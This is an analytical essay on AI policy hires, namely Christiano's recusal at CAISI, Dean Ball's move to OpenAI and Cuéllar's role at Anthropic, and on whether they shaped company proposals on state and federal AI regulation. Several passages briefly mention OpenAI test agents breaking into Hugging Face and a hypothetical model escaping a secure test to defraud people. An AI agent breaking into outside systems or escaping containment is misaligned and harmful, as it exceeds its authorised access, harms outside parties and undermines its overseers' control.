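Recusal works best when a conflict concerns an identifiable decision. Christiano has promised to take no part in CAISI's evaluations, so he can't soften a test of OpenAI's next model or press for a harsh reading of Anthropic's results. A promise to avoid only OpenAI's evaluations would still have let him influence rivals' results. A director who handled a rival's test results could also learn its weaknesses before the public did.

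American law would probably require some of this anyway. Section 208 of title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime for federal employees, including part-time advisers who count as government employees, to take part in certain matters that affect the finances of an organisation they serve as director or trustee. The law covers decisions about a particular company and can cover rules aimed at a single industry, but it does not cover broad policy affecting many different groups. General advice on making AI systems safer might or might not be covered.

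Recusal does little to limit the use of what Christiano already knows. He designed and ran government tests, so he knows what they look for and where they are weak. That knowledge could help OpenAI even if he disclosed nothing secret. If he told a committee that the company should examine a certain kind of failure more closely, the remark could prepare OpenAI for the government's next test. It could also make the model safer, which is the purpose of the test, and nobody outside the meeting could tell which effect was larger. What he learns about OpenAI's unpublished models will also affect his advice to CAISI on research, even if he never mentions the company.

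Christiano's absence from the meeting also doesn't change how his colleagues behave. The CAISI staff who evaluate OpenAI's models know that a senior adviser to their agency sits on the committee that will read the results. They might unconsciously go easy on the company, as the SEC accountants seem to have done with clients of their old firms, though having a colleague on a company's board is a weaker tie than having worked for its auditor. Some might even be stricter with OpenAI to avoid any appearance of favour.

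The published terms impose no matching restriction on Christiano's role at OpenAI. If the Safety and Security Committee discusses a poor result from CAISI, he can take part, although he advises the agency that produced it. He might be the member best able to explain why the test is sound, but he might also know enough about its limits to help the company dispute it. Recusing himself from those discussions would remove the conflict, but the committee would lose the knowledge that made him worth appointing.

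The government faces the same trade-off. Christiano has promised to stay out of all model testing, which is central to CAISI's work. He can still advise on research priorities, risk reduction and perhaps standards. When he joined the agency in 2024, he gave up his seat at Anthropic and could work on everything else. His new arrangement lets him keep both posts, but the wider his recusal, the less useful he is to the agency.

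Outsiders can verify a complete resignation, like Matheny's from the trust, more easily than a recusal, because they can see whether someone still holds a post but not whether an adviser joined a conversation he should have left. The OpenAI Foundation's single-sentence footnote doesn't specify who decides what counts as "OpenAI-related" or whether anyone will keep a record. CAISI could settle much of this by publishing the subjects Christiano advises it on, without disclosing his advice.

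## What policy hires wrote before, and what their companies did after

Paul Christiano put his views in writing when he joined OpenAI's board, so anyone can check later whether the company moved towards them. Some policy staff left a much longer written record. Dean Ball published a detailed plan for regulating AI more than a year before OpenAI hired him, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar helped to lead the study behind a California law that Anthropic endorsed. The companies also date their own proposals, so outsiders can compare the two records. Without internal documents, this is the closest they can come to testing whether these people influenced the companies.

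### How to read the dates

If a company held a position before it hired someone who shares it, the match is more likely due to selection than to influence. If the company moves towards the views in the person's earlier writing only after the hire, the person may have influenced it, but the timing doesn't prove that. If the company moves away from those views, that is some evidence against influence, at least on that subject.

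Specific proposals are better evidence of a hire's influence than general views. Many people in the industry think AI safety rules should be federal, so a company taking this view after hiring someone who holds it tells us little about whether the hire changed its position. If the company adopted an unusual scheme from the new employee's own paper, including its odd details, coincidence would be an unlikely explanation.

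The hiring date is also an imprecise dividing line between before and after, since people can advise executives, or argue with them, for years before joining the company. A company's published proposals also may not match its lobbying.

### What Dean Ball wrote

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) looked for an alternative to government regulators, which he thought would adapt too slowly, and to lawsuits, which would leave the first rules to judges and juries with no expertise. When he published it in April 2025, he worked outside government, with posts at Fathom, the Mercatus Center and the Foundation for American Innovation.

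Under his plan, a government commission would license private organisations to set safety standards and certify AI developers. Developers could choose whether to take part and which organisation to use, and each would face a yearly audit. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of a certified developer's model could not sue the developer. The protection would not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent behaviour.

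Developers might tend to choose the most lenient certifier. Ball's answer was that the commission could revoke a careless certifier's licence, and every developer it had certified would then lose its protection. A company could therefore lose its protection because of a disaster caused by another company with the same lax certifier.

Ball defended the legal protection by comparing AI with other basic technologies. Fraud victims can't sue the phone company just because the fraudster used its lines, he argued, and intelligence has so many possible uses that a court could call almost any misuse of it foreseeable. But an AI developer can train its model to refuse fraudsters, which a phone company can't do with its lines, so the comparison is weaker than it looks. Ball would still hold companies liable for what their own systems do. If an OpenAI model escaped from a secure test and started defrauding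 people online, for example, he thought OpenAI "could and likely should face tort liability".

Ball named *Regulatory Markets*, a 2023 paper by Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark, as one of his main inspirations. So if an AI company proposes licensed private regulators, Ball would be only one possible source of the idea.

He then worked at the White House as the main staff author of the AI Action Plan, published in July 2025. According to Republic World's *Who Is Dean Ball?*, the policies he promoted there included more computing capacity and data centres, support for open-source AI and fewer regulatory barriers. These policies would help every American AI company, so they are weak evidence that OpenAI hired him in return for a favour. The Next Web's *Ahead of its IPO, OpenAI hires Trump's AI-policy architect* (2026) raised the broader worry that his move makes it harder to separate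 writing the rules from benefiting from them.

Ball has since criticized the administration. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, a podcast interview from June 2026, he estimated that it had done 30% to 40% of what he had hoped for from the plan. He thought senior officials had betrayed the plan's spirit, most of all by imposing export controls on frontier models with about 90 minutes' notice. Foreign partners had told him they feared exactly this, that the Americans would switch off the models in anger. He also said that if he had still been in government, he would have resigned over the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk.

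Ball made these remarks after accepting the job at OpenAI, and in them he defended OpenAI's main rival against his former colleagues. He seems attached to the plan he drafted, rather than simply loyal to the government he had served or to his next employer. He judges the officials who inherited the plan by how closely they follow it.

### The terms on which he joined

Ball wrote in *That Untravell'd World* that June that he had already been thinking for a few months about joining a frontier AI company when OpenAI approached him. He started on 6 July. His Strategic Futures team works with the technical staff and the lawyers on legislative proposals and the company's internal rules. A separate group under Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, handles lobbying. In the podcast interview, Ball said his team would look six to twelve months ahead. He expected the most important decisions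 to concern models that a company uses internally before release, which are not covered by laws that take effect only when a model is released.

He negotiated unusual freedom to disagree publicly with OpenAI's leaders, and nobody at the company may approve or edit his blog, his posts on X or his forthcoming book. The exceptions include confidential plans and lawsuits involving OpenAI. Jason Kwon, his manager, told Axios that the company wanted him to "pressure-test" its thinking.

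Ball didn't expect any disagreement to be stark. He had talked with OpenAI's leaders for years and believed they shared many of his objectives and values, and he wrote, "that's why I took the job!" By his own account, then, he chose an employer whose leaders already agreed with him on much, though he had also had plenty of opportunity to influence them before they employed him.

Ball also remains a non-resident senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation. The foundation's leaders, Graves and Bodach (2026), described his move to OpenAI as "closer to an expansion of our relationship than an exit" in *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures*. In his 2025 paper, Ball had suggested keeping people with recent experience in frontier AI companies off the boards of private regulators and capping their share of the staff. Think tanks that advise on the same subjects have no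 such rules, and the foundation now shares a fellow with a company whose products it writes about.

### OpenAI's proposals before and after July 2026

In 2025 OpenAI argued that state AI laws could undermine national security. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Fortune (*Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, 2026) that OpenAI's policy ideas of April 2026 were a real improvement on earlier documents, and praised the company's suggestions on auditing and incident reporting. He also pointed to OpenAI executives' involvement in Leading the Future, a political group that lobbies for policies friendly to the AI industry.

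The larger change came on 2 June 2026, when OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), its blueprint for federal law. The Institute for Security and Technology's commentary, also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, explains that OpenAI now wanted Congress to build on state laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, an approach OpenAI called "reverse federalism". According to Zvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, the requirements would include independent audits, incident reports and whistleblower protection, and a stronger CAISI would be the main federal body. Farrell's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) presented the blueprint as a break with the administration.

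All this happened more than a month before Ball's first day. That same month, he praised the three state laws for converging on similar transparency rules, so OpenAI hired someone who already agreed with its new position on state law. The company may have been talking to him by early June, but nothing published connects him with the blueprint.

Nine days after he started, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) still promoted reverse federalism. On 9 September, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) went further, calling for mandatory national safety requirements and endorsing four more California bills. One of them, SB 813, sets up a process for approving independent organisations to assess AI risks.

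| Subject | Ball's paper, April 2025 | OpenAI, June 2026 | OpenAI since Ball started |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks safety | Private organisations licensed by a government commission | Independent assessors and a stronger CAISI | Independent assessors, with support for California's approval process |
| Whether companies must take part | No, but those that do get legal protection | Federal requirements modelled on state laws | Yes, for the companies with the most capable systems |
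| International agreement | No path to it at present | A body that could coordinate a slowdown | Compatible standards on when to slow or stop |
| Slowing down | Each lost month could matter in the race with China | Sometimes necessary | Limits on capability, agreed between companies |

Of OpenAI's public policy positions, its endorsement of SB 813 is the most likely to reflect Ball's influence. The endorsement came two months after he arrived, and the bill resembles the first step of his 2025 plan. He and Lehane would both prefer a federal system but would accept a state one in the meantime.

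However, Lehane's post leaves out the distinctive parts of Ball's plan. Lehane did not propose protection from lawsuits in return for certification or suggest that certifiers should compete for customers. He also criticised the present "fragmented system of private governance", meaning companies setting their own safety rules, whereas Ball had used "private governance" as the name of his remedy.

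OpenAI also endorsed the bill as one of a group of four. The others concern standards for AI auditors, the safety of children who use companion chatbots, and the screening of synthetic DNA orders. Lehane wrote that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of the four, without naming them, and had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities. Such a general change looks more like a decision by the company's leaders than the work of one specialist.

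Executives had plenty of reasons for such a decision and might well have reached the same conclusions without a new colleague from the White House. OpenAI had paused some of its development work after its test agents broke into Hugging Face over the summer. In early September it released GPT-6 Astra, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

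OpenAI's internal policies match Ball's concerns more closely. In June he had said that the most important decisions would be about internal use. By September OpenAI required an alignment test before its staff could widely use a model like Astra, and it was writing a framework for reporting serious incidents of misalignment. Ball's mandate covers internal governance, so he could have contributed. But the break-in at Hugging Face had already given the company an urgent reason to watch its unreleased models, and the technical staff would have had to design most of these safeguards.

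Ball told Axios that he wanted a formal policy for reporting serious incidents publicly. "Right now we don't have one, and that's the big issue," he said (*Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). His terms allow this sort of mild public criticism of his employer.

A company's proposals can also differ from its lobbying. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator and a critic of the industry, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits, including one in Massachusetts. In a post the same day, Lehane listed independent audits in the Massachusetts legislation among the measures OpenAI has supported. Both men could be right if OpenAI opposed one version and accepted another. Comparing Ball's writings only with OpenAI's official statements leaves out its lobbying, and Ball may have less influence over the lobbying than over the statements.

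The incident at Hugging Face also tested a view he wrote about in 2025, that a company should be liable if its model escapes from a test and harms outsiders. He used OpenAI as his example. He is free to repeat this on his blog unless somebody sues. The exception for litigation may then stop him, at the point when his opinion would cost his employer most.

### The limits that OpenAI proposed in November

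In a lecture at Harvard in October, Ball criticised what he called a "silent consensus" in the AI industry that machines will inevitably replace people as the driving force of society. He said people accept this future because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). OpenAI published a version of the lecture on its website on 18 November, and Ball noted in *The Silent Consensus* (2026) that the views were his own.

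Twelve days later, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. They proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable, and developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

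Ball and his bosses published essays close together arguing that people must choose the future instead of drifting into it, but OpenAI's leaders had made the same argument before he joined. Altman and Pachocki wrote in June that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want" and proposed an international organisation that could slow development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. The proposal to tie limits to perplexity came from Pachocki, who published it on 22 November, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

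Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that Altman and Brockman's proposal gives governments no specific role and does not explain who would check that companies kept to the limits, or what would happen if one broke them. Ball's 2025 paper, by contrast, centered on who should do the checking. He had also warned that competitors who share safety information directly risk breaking antitrust law, so they need a third party in between.

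A rival's proposal was closer to Ball's plan on this point. A few hours earlier, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, where Ball has never worked, had called for a law under which public agencies or licensed third parties would test models and could block their training or release. Clark had helped develop the idea of licensed testers years before, and it would also occur to anyone who looked at how governments regulate aircraft or medicines. If OpenAI had made Amodei's proposal, it would have looked like strong evidence of Ball's influence, so a match between a hire's earlier writing and a company's later proposal can easily mislead.

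Ball's thinking seems to have changed as much as the company's. In 2025 he hoped AI governance would achieve "a modicum of order" and worried about losing even a month to China. By June 2026 he was interested in the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, sending companies a letter assuring them that it would not treat a narrow agreement to slow down as a cartel. In September he wrote that a real loss of control was "entirely possible" without action. He had accepted OpenAI's offer before both of these later statements, so he may have been adapting to its outlook. Or he and OpenAI's leaders may have become worried together as they watched the same models improve.

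### Cuéllar and SB 53

The order of events is much clearer for Cuéllar. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have regulated the most powerful AI models, and set up a working group of academics and industry experts to recommend a better approach. Cuéllar was one of its leaders. When the group published its draft report in 2025, Anthropic agreed with its emphasis on transparency.

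Senator Scott Wiener, who had written the vetoed bill, then designed SB 53 to follow the group's findings, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. The bill would give large developers 15 days to report critical incidents. In September 2025, Anthropic became the first large AI company to endorse it. Anthropic welcomed the working group's principle of "trust but verify" and contrasted the bill's disclosure rules with what it called the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before.

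Cuéllar became an Anthropic trustee four months after the company endorsed the bill and joined its staff seven months later, so neither post can explain why Anthropic supported it. A good explanation of the sequence is that Anthropic recruited him because it already agreed with his report and had backed the bill that came out of it.

The dates also make it possible to suspect that Cuéllar helped Anthropic first and got the job later. The disclosure rules were lighter than those in the vetoed bill, which suited Anthropic and its rivals equally. Senator Scott Wiener's office described SB 53 as turning into law the voluntary commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made. Such a law changes little for companies that keep their commitments, but a company seeking a private favour would be unlikely to choose a law that also binds it. Cuéllar was also only one of the group's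 leaders, and the legislature and the governor made the decisions.

Support for SB 53 was also not unusual among the people AI companies later hired. Ball had opposed SB 1047 but praised SB 53's "respect for technical reality", according to AI News' *Anthropic Backs California's AI Safety Bill SB 53, Breaking with Tech Opposition*. OpenAI now lists SB 53 among the state laws it has supported. AI policy professionals agreed on disclosure rules more widely than the fight over SB 1047 suggested, so a shared opinion on SB 53 is weak evidence of who persuaded whom.

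Cuéllar joined Anthropic's staff in August 2026. The company's main new proposal since then, which Amodei put forward in his own name, goes far beyond disclosure. It calls for tests by licensed bodies, and for developers to wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to help build its successor. This could count as a stronger version of "trust but verify". But by June, before Cuéllar took the job, Anthropic had already called for the option to pause development, and its models had become much more powerful since he wrote his report.

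Cuéllar's views on foreign policy also matched Anthropic's when he arrived. The company's announcement of his appointment quoted him as saying that "democracies must set the terms on which this technology advances", and Amodei had been making a similar case for years. Cuéllar's own influence may be easiest to see on subjects where Anthropic had no settled position, such as how to verify international limits on AI. He co-chaired a task force on nuclear proliferation before he joined, and some AI executives already look to arms control as a model. If Anthropic proposes inspections like those in arms control treaties, his earlier work would make him a plausible source of the idea.

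### Party ties at Anthropic

The same comparison can test the partisan claim that the former Biden staff whose recruitment irritated Trump officials shaped Anthropic's policies. If they had, the company's positions should have changed when they arrived and changed again when it recruited Republicans.

Trump officials' irritation over Anthropic's policy hires is easier to document than any change in policy. Sarah Heck, whom Anthropic promoted in 2025 after dropping a Republican candidate, had worked in the Obama administration. Jack Clark told The Information that the company was adding another person, who would report to Heck and be its main contact in Washington, but he declined to reveal that person's party. At about the same time, Anthropic opposed a proposed ban on state AI regulation. This gave Trump officials a reason to be annoyed that was unrelated to its staff's backgrounds.

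Chip export policy offers the closest thing to evidence that the Biden-era hires had an effect. In March 2025 Anthropic asked the Trump administration to tighten a rule that President Biden's officials had issued that January. According to Export Compliance Daily's *AI Firm Calls on Trump to Tighten Chip Controls* (2025), Anthropic wanted to reduce the number of advanced Nvidia chips that a middle group of countries could buy without a licence, because smugglers might exploit the allowance. One might expect people who had worked for Biden to defend his rule. However, the hires and the request both date from early 2025, so the timing doesn't show which came first.

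The later testimony of one of those hires is better evidence about loyalty. Testifying for Anthropic at a Senate hearing in December 2025, Chhabra (2025) said the Biden administration, in which he had held a senior post working on AI, had not acted decisively or quickly enough to extend America's lead in the technology. This counts against the idea that he still spoke for his old colleagues. But he may have wanted stricter controls at the time and lost the argument inside the White House, and the criticism was also convenient to make before a Republican Senate.

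Anthropic then built ties with Republicans. The Washington Examiner reported that it used lobbying firms connected to each party, and Chris Liddell joined its board in February 2026. Two weeks later the company refused the Pentagon's terms, and it has kept its restrictions since. It had backed SB 53 before Liddell arrived, and by November Amodei wanted a much stricter law. Anthropic did not move any of these positions closer to the administration's after the Republican appointments.

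Anthropic again chose a former Obama aide, Cuéllar, to repair its relations with Washington. *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy* (Constantin, 2026) describes the relationship he inherited as deeply strained. Oren Cass, a friend of Cuéllar's and the founder of the conservative think tank American Compass, told Reuters that Cuéllar would be "open-minded" about the administration's positions, Business Standard reported. The two had organised bipartisan lunches for years.

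OpenAI broke with the White House on AI safety in June 2026 and only afterwards announced that it was hiring Dean Ball, the main author of President Trump's AI plan. Since Ball arrived, the company has asked Congress for mandatory rules, while the administration has largely resisted binding regulation.
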